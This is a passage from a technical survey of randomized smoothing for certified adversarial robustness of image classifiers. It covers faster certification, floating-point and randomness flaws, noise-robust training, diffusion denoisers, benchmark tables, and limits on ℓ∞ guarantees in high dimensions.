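Larger reductions in sampling have required a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of the sampling with a proxy test, which runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and accepts the label if the network's confidence is above a threshold. The method sets the threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and choosing a value at which those that fail it rarely pass the proxy test. It aims for at most 5% of future inputs to both have a label that an attacker has changed and pass the proxy test.

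An attacker could also try to raise the proxy's approval rate, so the threshold needs a margin, which can be calculated from the slope limit in the smoothing theorem. With σ = 0.5 and attacks of size up to 0.14, a rate of 2.7% on unaltered images cannot rise above 5% under attack. For attacks of size up to 0.75, the rate on unaltered images would have to be below 0.1%, and a few hundred images are not enough to establish that.

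On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy method needed 51 runs of the network per image: 50 to choose the label and one for the proxy. Ordinary smoothing used 2,000. Certified accuracy was 48.5% with the proxy method and 56.1% with ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy's result is negative. It certified about as many images as ordinary smoothing but used 829 runs on average, about 2.4 times fewer.

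In both versions, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs and not for each one, so the error rate can be above 5% for some classes of image. The guarantee also assumes that the original images, before any attack, come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. If attackers could choose the original images, they could concentrate on the classes where the proxy is weakest.

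*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. It then compared the predictions with real counts on a separate set of images and subtracted a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. One run of the second network replaced 10,000 runs of the first, and the share of images both correctly labelled and certified at any positive radius fell by less than one percentage point. The computation saved exceeded the computation used for training after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

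This guarantee also holds only on average, and the main comparison allowed a failure probability of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label is stable, but the system returns the second network's label. The calibration covers only images from the same source as the calibration set, which excludes images that an attacker has altered. The second network could therefore mislabel an altered image even where the smoothed classifier would not.

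Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged method returns a radius for each input, but it relies on an approximation. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how quickly the network's internal features change with the input. It then estimates how noise would spread the scores for each label, treating the network as linear near the image. It replaces this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little compute because the network does not run again. The method counts how often each label has the highest probability, then computes a lower bound and a radius as CERTIFY does.

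Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image.

The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, although Lin and colleagues describe these certificates as formal guarantees. It leaves out the error from treating the network as linear, which could be large because a linear approximation is reliable for small changes, while noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the estimated spread of scores when that spread is small, but this doesn't mean that the estimate matches the real network.

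The reported results suggest that the Laplace-bridged method does not describe the same smoothed classifier as ordinary smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified the correct label at radius 0 for 8.4% of images, and the Laplace-bridged method did so for 85.4%. A certificate at radius 0 means only that the label's estimated share of the noisy copies is reliably above one half. Ordinary smoothing estimates that share by counting 100,000 votes. If both methods described the same classifier, then for about three quarters of the images the Laplace-bridged method would be certifying a majority that the direct count did not find. Its radii are therefore best read as fast estimates, since the smoothing theorem does not apply to them.

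### From the theorem to running code

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and perfectly random Gaussian noise, which computers don't provide. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can produce false certificates. Rounding errors can also invalidate proofs based on a network's weights.

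When a computer adds noise to a pixel, the rounding can leave traces of the original brightness in the last digits of the result. A classifier that detects these traces can tell which image the noisy copy came from. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, but rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. Voráček and Hein estimated that a typical small photograph shares only about two in ten million of its noisy copies with some image that differs from it by at most two brightness levels at every pixel.

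They built a simple classifier to exploit this. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although an input about 0.8 away had a different label. They also built a classifier that got certificates of radius 3 for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each had an adversarial example within distance 1. Someone who knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to fake a good result for a regulator.

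They fix this by rounding each noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness levels before the network receives it. The program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so it never adds noise in floating-point arithmetic. This reduced the certified radius in the first example to 0.6, which is consistent with the different label at a distance of 0.8.

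The repair barely changed the certified accuracy of ordinary networks. With σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 50.2% both before and after the repair. Voráček and Hein demonstrated the faults on classifiers they had designed to fail, but finding no difference on a few ordinary networks does not prove that those networks' original certificates were sound.

Drawing noise in this way raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds, but using the same noise for every image removed nearly all of the extra time. Each certificate then still has a 0.1% chance of being false, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw can make many certificates false. The noise also has to stay secret from anyone who can choose the inputs.

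Voráček and Hein point out another assumption, that the base classifier's answers do not depend on earlier inputs or answers. A program that returned one label for its first million runs and a different label afterwards could easily obtain false certificates.

The repair for rounding still needs a reliable source of random numbers. Most software uses a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting value. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) found that an attacker could distort the estimated robustness by a factor of up to 81, in either direction, by making a very small change to the generator. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests that NIST recommends, at their default settings.

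Attackers have tampered with random number generators before. Dahiya and colleagues cite a generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as an encryption standard and that had a hidden weakness. They recommend that NIST update its tests to suit machine learning, where the exact shape of the noise distribution matters, and note that people who use smoothing rarely check whether their noise is actually Gaussian.

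## Making the base classifier accurate under noise, and the results so far

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is large only if the classifier labels noisy copies of the input correctly, which an ordinary network rarely does. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves almost every noisy copy an ℓ2 distance of about 97 from the original. Cohen and colleagues explain that natural images and their noisy copies hardly overlap once σ is moderately large. Smoothing therefore gives a network trained only on clean images inputs unlike those in its training data.

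When Salman, Sun and colleagues smoothed a standard ImageNet network in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), it labelled only 12% of unaltered test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed standard network scored about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Training for noise

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep the original label. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network this way and got the following results on 500 ImageNet test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

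| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The original table lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. That looks like a slip, because 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The 44% comes from a later comparison by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

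Salman, Yang and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in 2019. At each training step, they looked for a small change to the image that would mislead the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3.0. Clean accuracy fell by two to four percentage points. *MACER* trains the network to increase the certified radius directly, without searching for misleading changes. Its certified accuracy was similar at radius 0.5, at 57%, but only 14% at radius 3.0.

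A third approach, from *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), adds a penalty to an existing training method. Write q(x + ε) for the network's list of confidence scores on one noisy copy, and q̄ for the average of these lists over many copies. The penalty is

λ × average of KL(q̄ ‖ q(x + ε)) + η × H(q̄)

KL measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another, and H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are all equal. λ and η set the weight of each part. The first part penalises differences between the prediction for each copy and the average prediction. A network could avoid that penalty by giving every class the same probability on every copy, so the second part penalises high entropy. With this penalty, certified accuracy was 44% at radius 1.0 and 17% at radius 3.0, compared with 37% and 12% for training with noise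 alone.

### Removing the noise first

All of these methods require a classifier trained specially for smoothing. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an already trained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any function, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not find or remove the attacker's change, as several broken defences had tried to do.

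Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser to produce images that the classifier would label the same way as the clean originals than by training it to reproduce the original pixels. Adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser on substitute networks. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose weights they could not see. The 33% was still well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached by training the classifier with noise.

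Better denoisers changed this. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, so its training covers Gaussian noise of every strength. Carlini and colleagues realised that they could use a published diffusion model without changing it. During training, the model receives images of the form

√α × x + √(1 − α) × z

where x is the clean image, z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number rises. Dividing by √α leaves x plus noise of standard deviation √((1 − α)/α). To smooth with a given σ, we find the step where this expression equals σ, multiply the noisy copy by √α and ask the model for its estimate of the clean image. The unmodified classifier then labels that estimate. One diffusion model therefore works for every σ, whereas Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for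 each.

Carlini and colleagues used one denoising step because the classifier was more accurate on images denoised in one step than in many. They suggest that the first estimate uses all the information in the noisy image, while each further step adds noise and can only destroy information. *DensePure* (2022) runs the full multi-step denoising several times and takes a vote, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 7%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra steps lowered clean accuracy, and that going from one vote to five lowered it further but raised certified accuracy. Voting mostly helps with easy images, where it makes an already common label nearly unanimous.

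Repeated denoising is also very slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that certifying one ImageNet image with *DensePure* took up to 52 minutes. They replaced the separate denoiser and classifier with a single network. They first trained it to give similar internal representations to points with slightly different amounts of noise on the same denoising path, then trained it to predict the labels. Compared with earlier diffusion methods, this reduced computation by a factor of 85 on average and raised certified accuracy by an average of 5.3%. The network still has to run thousands of times per image, which *LipNeXt* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer certificates computed from a network's weights.

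### When the denoiser gets it wrong

When there is a lot of noise, a denoiser has to fill in missing details and may turn the picture into something else. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call such pictures hallucinated. Training the classifier on all denoised images would teach it, for example, to label a dog picture that now looks like a cat as a dog. They trained it only on denoised images that the classifier still labelled correctly or, if there were none, on the one closest to being labelled correctly. They updated only 1% of the classifier's parameters, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 29.5% to 39.4%.

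Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, took nearly the opposite approach. If the model estimates the noise z as ẑ, the denoised image is

x + σ(z − ẑ)

so any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that would leave the most misleading errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Both methods improved on the unmodified classifier, so it is unclear whether the hardest denoised images are better left out or emphasised.

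### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. Most of the figures up to 2022 come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison. The figures for adversarial training are rounded from tests in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
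| Training with noise | 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Adversarial training | 2019 | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| *MACER* | 2020 | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Consistency penalty | 2020 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 24 | 17 |
| Specially trained denoiser | 2020 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion model, unmodified classifier | 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion model, classifier trained on difficult noise | 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

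The unmodified diffusion model and classifier beat the previous best result by 14 points at radius 0.5 but trailed it by 10 points at radius 3.0, where another method had reached 23.4%. Some of the gain may come from using a better classifier, which had 305 million parameters, was trained on extra data, and labelled 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly without smoothing. But the method's main advantage is that it can use the best available classifier without retraining it.

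The 2025 figures, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, are the highest in the table but are based on only 100 test images, compared with 1,000 for the 2022 figures. With 100 images, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so 74% is not clearly better than 71.1%. The improvement at larger radii is more convincing. At radius 1.5, the same paper's figure rose from 40% with the unmodified classifier to 56% after training, and at radius 3.0 it rose from 13% to 29%.

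In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add randomness inside a network whose layers limit how much a change can grow. They claim to beat leading defences, but their results of 55.6% at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1.0 and 24.8% at 2.0 are all lower than the diffusion results from 2022, which are missing from their main table. Their figures for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 are also surprisingly low, with 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%.

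On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5% in 2022, when Carlini and colleagues also trained their classifier on denoised images. At radius 1.0, it rose from 22% to 46.6% in Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests, so more than half of the images still have no correct certificate at that radius. A change of radius 1.0 is equivalent to moving one of a single pixel's three colour values from its minimum to its maximum.

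These gains came from better base classifiers. For many images, a sharper proof could not have added much. Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples within twice the certified radius for 53% of their certified ImageNet images, so no valid certificate for the same smoothed classifier could double the radius for those images.

### The trade-off set by σ

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun and colleagues report these certified accuracies, in percent, for ImageNet networks trained with noise. The radius 0 column gives the percentage of inputs classified correctly with a certificate of any radius.

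| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the maximum that can be certified, which is 3.81σ with 100,000 samples. Tables of best results, like the one in the previous subsection, usually show the result from the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Better networks lose less accuracy under noise, but they still lose some. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.6% without smoothing, and 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% with σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

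Certifying only some images can soften the trade-off. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) uses a smoothed network for some inputs and a more accurate, uncertified network for the rest, with a threshold that controls the split. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, one setting gave 82.4% ordinary accuracy and 20.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Another gave 65.8% and 35.4%.

### Choosing σ for each image

The σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image, but choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate. The smoothing theorem applies only when the votes at x and x + δ are taken with the same σ. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ, and the certificate doesn't cover votes taken with the new σ.

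Suppose inputs lie on a line, and the base classifier returns B between −1 and 1 and A everywhere else. With σ = 10 at x = 5, A gets about 93% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 14.7, which covers x = 0. But with σ = 0.25 at x = 0, nearly all the votes go to B, so the certificate at x = 5 is false. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a similar counterexample to a published method for choosing σ.

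Some researchers avoided the problem by storing every certified region and giving all later inputs in that region the same label. This makes the classifier's answers depend on which inputs came earlier.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that a varying σ still gives a valid guarantee if it is constant near the input. If σ is the same everywhere within distance Rσ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ gives a radius Rc, then the label cannot change within distance min(Rσ, Rc) of x. Every point in that region uses the same σ, so the usual comparison is valid there.

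Rσ comes from treating the choice of σ as another classification problem. A second smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, picks a value from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY gives a radius within which this choice cannot change, then runs again to certify the image's label. Each run has a failure probability of α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α. The second classifier is small, and the whole procedure took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

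The ImageNet results are in percent. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that yields a certificate.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

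Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Multiscale is better at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even though its classifier had no extra training. The dual method's advantage is that the same system can also certify some images at radius 2.0. This makes the trade-off less abrupt, but someone who cares about one particular radius would still do better with a fixed σ.

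### Easy images and narrow classes

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero. Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that a useless classifier can score well on this measure. A classifier that always answers "cat" gets unanimous votes everywhere, so with enough samples its certified radius on pictures of cats, and therefore its average, can be as large as we like.

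They compare this constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 100 samples per image, the second classifier has the higher average, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 samples, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead with more samples, even though it mislabels half the images.

The cause is the shape of the radius formula. With σ = 1, raising the correct label's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to the radius. Raising it from zero to 76% on a hard image adds the same amount, and raising it from zero to 49% adds nothing. Increasing the vote share on easy images can therefore add far more to the radius than increasing it on hard ones.

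Training methods have moved in that direction. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, plain noise training gave an average radius of 0.562 and labelled 68.7% of images correctly at radius 0. The best average radius before Sun and colleagues' work was 0.757, from a method that labelled 62.3% correctly at radius 0. Sun and colleagues raised the average radius slightly, to 0.760, by deliberately discarding hard images during training, giving easy ones more weight and looking for noise that still caused errors on them.

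The earlier methods still made real progress at larger radii. At radius 1.0, the same method raised certified accuracy from 23.7% to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of pA across the test images. They point out that a face-recognition system could have a high average radius and still consistently fail on certain faces.

Smoothing can also treat whole classes unequally. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that the region in which a smoothed classifier returns a label can shrink as σ grows, and that narrow regions disappear first. On a line with σ = 1, a class that occupies the interval from −1 to 1 shrinks only slightly, to about −0.93 to 0.93. The smoothed classifier never returns the label of a class that occupies only −0.5 to 0.5, because even at the centre that class gets only 38% of the votes.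 Inputs that belong to it can then receive valid certificates for the wrong class.

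## Other kinds of change and the effect of dimension

Gaussian noise protects against changes of limited ℓ2 size, but an attacker might instead repaint a few pixels, rotate the picture or change every pixel slightly. Other kinds of noise can protect against some of these changes. As before, we work out the most vote share the top label could lose under any permitted change, given the chosen noise, and check that it would keep a majority.

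*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) works out this loss for many distributions. The Neyman-Pearson argument still gives the worst base classifier, but the region where that classifier returns the top label is rarely a half-space, so the region's probability can be hard to compute.

### Uniform and Laplace noise

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|, where d is the number of values in the image. Uniform noise gives a simple certificate for this norm. We add an independent random number to each value, drawn from between −λ and λ with every number in that range equally likely.

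The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and the copies of x + δ fill the same cube moved by δ. Where the cubes overlap, the two clouds have the same density. The top label can therefore lose at most the share of the first cube that lies outside the second. Moving the cube by δᵢ along one side uncovers a share |δᵢ|/(2λ), so the total loss is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The label keeps its majority if

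‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(pA − 1/2)

Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), and its ℓ1 radius is −b ln(2(1 − pA)). Gaussian noise has an ℓ1 radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same as its ℓ2 radius. Yang and colleagues derived all three radii from one theorem and showed that no larger radius can be proved from pA alone. Here are the radii when each kind of noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| pA | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
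|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.86 |

Uniform noise does best when the majority is modest, and Laplace noise does best when the vote is nearly unanimous. In tests on ImageNet, with the best noise level chosen for each radius, uniform noise clearly did best. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Stability training teaches the network to give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies of an input.

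| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| Uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| Uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

Yang and colleagues also proved which shape of noise is best for inputs with a bare majority. It is a sphere for ℓ2 and a cube, rather than the ℓ1 ball, for ℓ1. These shapes are Wulff crystals, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the shapes that minimise a crystal's surface energy. For ℓ∞, the best shape is a polytope so complicated that it is hard to sample from. A sphere approximates it well, and spherical noise did better than cubic noise in their ℓ∞ tests.

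### Repainted pixels and patches

An ℓ0 attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, so adding noise to their values helps little. For each vote, random ablation instead blanks out most of the image, keeping only k randomly chosen pixels. Levine and Feizi used this approach, and Yang and colleagues cite them among the sources of ℓ0 guarantees.

Suppose the image has N pixels and the attacker changes s of them. If a vote hides all s, the network receives exactly what it would have received from the original image. The chance that at least one changed pixel remains visible is

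Δ = 1 − C(N − s, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from N. The top label can lose at most Δ of the votes, so it is safe if pA is above 1/2 + Δ.

For a 32 by 32 image with 50 visible pixels, the label needs more than 72% of the votes to be safe against 5 changed pixels, and more than 98% to be safe against 13. No vote share is enough for 14. Leaving fewer pixels visible raises this limit but makes the image harder to recognise.

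A patch attacker controls one small square, such as a sticker on a road sign. Keeping scattered pixels works badly here because some of them would usually land in the square. Keeping one vertical strip and hiding everything else works better. If the strip is 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strip positions. A 32-pixel-wide image has only 32 strip positions, if strips may wrap around the edge, so we can run the network on all of them and the certificate has no sampling error. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the leader to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe.

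### Rotations and shifts

Moving an edge by one pixel can change many brightness values by large amounts. As Cullen and colleagues point out, norm-based certificates are therefore unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Seferis and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with extending smoothing to such geometric changes. The extended method randomises the angle of rotation or the distance of the shift instead of the pixels.

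To protect against rotation, the smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If an attacker has rotated the image by 5 degrees, a random rotation of β degrees gives a total of β + 5. The attack only moves the centre of a one-dimensional Gaussian, so the original theorem gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA) degrees. With σ = 10 degrees and pA = 0.9, the label is safe against rotations of up to 12.8 degrees. Shifting the image works the same way, with two random numbers for the horizontal and vertical shifts.

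The proof requires that two rotations in a row have exactly the same effect as one rotation by the sum of their angles. Rotations of digital images don't quite satisfy this, because each one estimates new pixel values and may cut off the corners. A sound certificate has to allow for this error, for example by adding ordinary pixel noise as well. The certificate covers only the stated transformation, so an attacker who rotates the image and repaints part of it is outside the guarantee.

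Smoothing also extends beyond labels for single images:

- Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, and smoothing can take a separate vote for each. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this to certify maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier's answer.
- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, Khilji and colleagues certified that three controllers in a simulated environment would avoid a safety penalty with probability above one half, as long as the total shift to the centre of the noise stayed within 0.02.
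- Against poisoned training data, the noise goes into the training set, and networks trained on many randomly altered versions of it vote on each new input.

### Converting ℓ2 into ℓ∞

The most common test for images limits the ℓ∞ size of the change. A change of ε in all d values has an ℓ2 size of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, which shrinks as images get larger.

| Image | d | ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8 levels |
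|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 7.97 levels | 1.00 |
| Colour, 32 by 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 4.60 levels | 1.74 |
| Colour, 224 by 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.66 levels | 12.2 |

ImageNet tests usually allow changes of 4 or 8 brightness levels. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so the smallest possible change is one level, and a guarantee of 0.66 levels covers no altered file.

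Covering 4 levels on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, and the best results so far are well below that. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 29% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, which covers just under 2 levels. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius, which requires a unanimous vote, is 3.81σ, so covering 8 levels would require σ of at least 3.2.

With Gaussian noise, no better conversion is possible from pA alone, because the worst base classifier is a half-space that can face any direction, including the one in which every pixel changes equally.

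### Why other noise doesn't remove the limit

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give natural guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that changing the distribution does not avoid the √d factor for ℓ∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues gave the simplest argument in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020). They assumed the noise for each value is drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with mean zero and variance σ². They also assumed the certificate uses only pA and pB, with pA at least one half, and must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities.

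Consider a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. An ε of σ/√d is therefore enough to move the total by a full standard deviation. Working this out exactly, Kumar and colleagues proved that the ℓ∞ radius is at most

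σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this limit is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d. Other noise of this kind could therefore certify a radius at most about three times as large for the same pA and pB. It could still help if networks classified noisy inputs more accurately under it, but on CIFAR-10 the shape of the noise had almost no effect on accuracy.

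Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, does much worse for ℓ∞. Its ℓ∞ radius is always below 2λ/d, because shifting a cube slightly along every axis leaves very little overlap with the original cube. On ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 1, the radius is less than 0.006 of a brightness level.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any fixed noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. They required the guarantee to hold for every base classifier and every input where pA − pB is above some threshold τ. If the label can never change within ℓ∞ distance ε of such an input, then the noise variance, averaged over all the values, must be at least

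(ε²d/800) × (1 − τ)/τ²

They also proved that the variance of at least 99% of the values must grow in proportion to d.

The proof relies on the noisy copies of the original input overlapping enough in distribution with those of the changed input, since otherwise some base classifier could distinguish them and change its answer. The permitted ℓ∞ changes include ones of ℓ2 length ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be wide in all those directions.

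This shows how fast the noise has to grow, but the constant is very loose. For ImageNet, a limit of 8 levels and τ = 0.2, the formula requires a standard deviation of about 1.9, while Gaussian noise with two labels would need about 48. The result alone doesn't rule out a distribution that needs much less noise than the Gaussian, but Kumar and colleagues' bound rules out most of that improvement when the noise is independent across pixels.

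Yang and colleagues' result is the broadest, because it lets the noise distribution vary with the input in any way. It assumes two classes, a certificate based only on pA, and two conditions:

- Robustness: if any label has a share of at least 1/2 + s at x, it still has at least 1/2 everywhere within distance ε.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier gives a label shares that differ by at least t.

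If s is a small enough fraction of t, then ε is at most a constant times 1/√d for ℓ∞, and at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The theorem gives no numerical values for these constants. Whether the limit holds for more than two classes is an open question, but current methods compare the labels two at a time, so it applies to them as well.

The accuracy condition is quite demanding for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so they must remain distinguishable after noise is added, even though recognising a dog does not depend on one pixel.

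### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated the worry about dimension. At the same noise level σ, a person can recognise a hummingbird more easily in an image of 224 by 224 pixels than in one of 56 by 56, because neighbouring pixels in the larger image carry much the same information and their noise averages out.

They proved this by starting with a smoothed classifier for small images and building one for images twice as wide and twice as high. The new base classifier averages each block of four pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the σ and get exactly the same votes. Its certified ℓ2 radius is therefore twice as large.

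But √d has also doubled, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels becomes 2.0 at 224 by 224, and both guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 1.3 brightness levels. This is consistent with the 2020 results. The variance grows in proportion to d, as Blum and colleagues require, and the noise hides single-pixel differences, which violates Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition.

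Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to make the ℓ∞ guarantee worse, but this construction doesn't improve it either. The construction also uses only the detail in the small image. In the 2019 experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier certified 43% of images at radius 0.5, or 2.3 levels, while the ImageNet classifier certified 12% at radius 3.0, or 2.0 levels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the two datasets differ in more than resolution.

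### Using structure in the images

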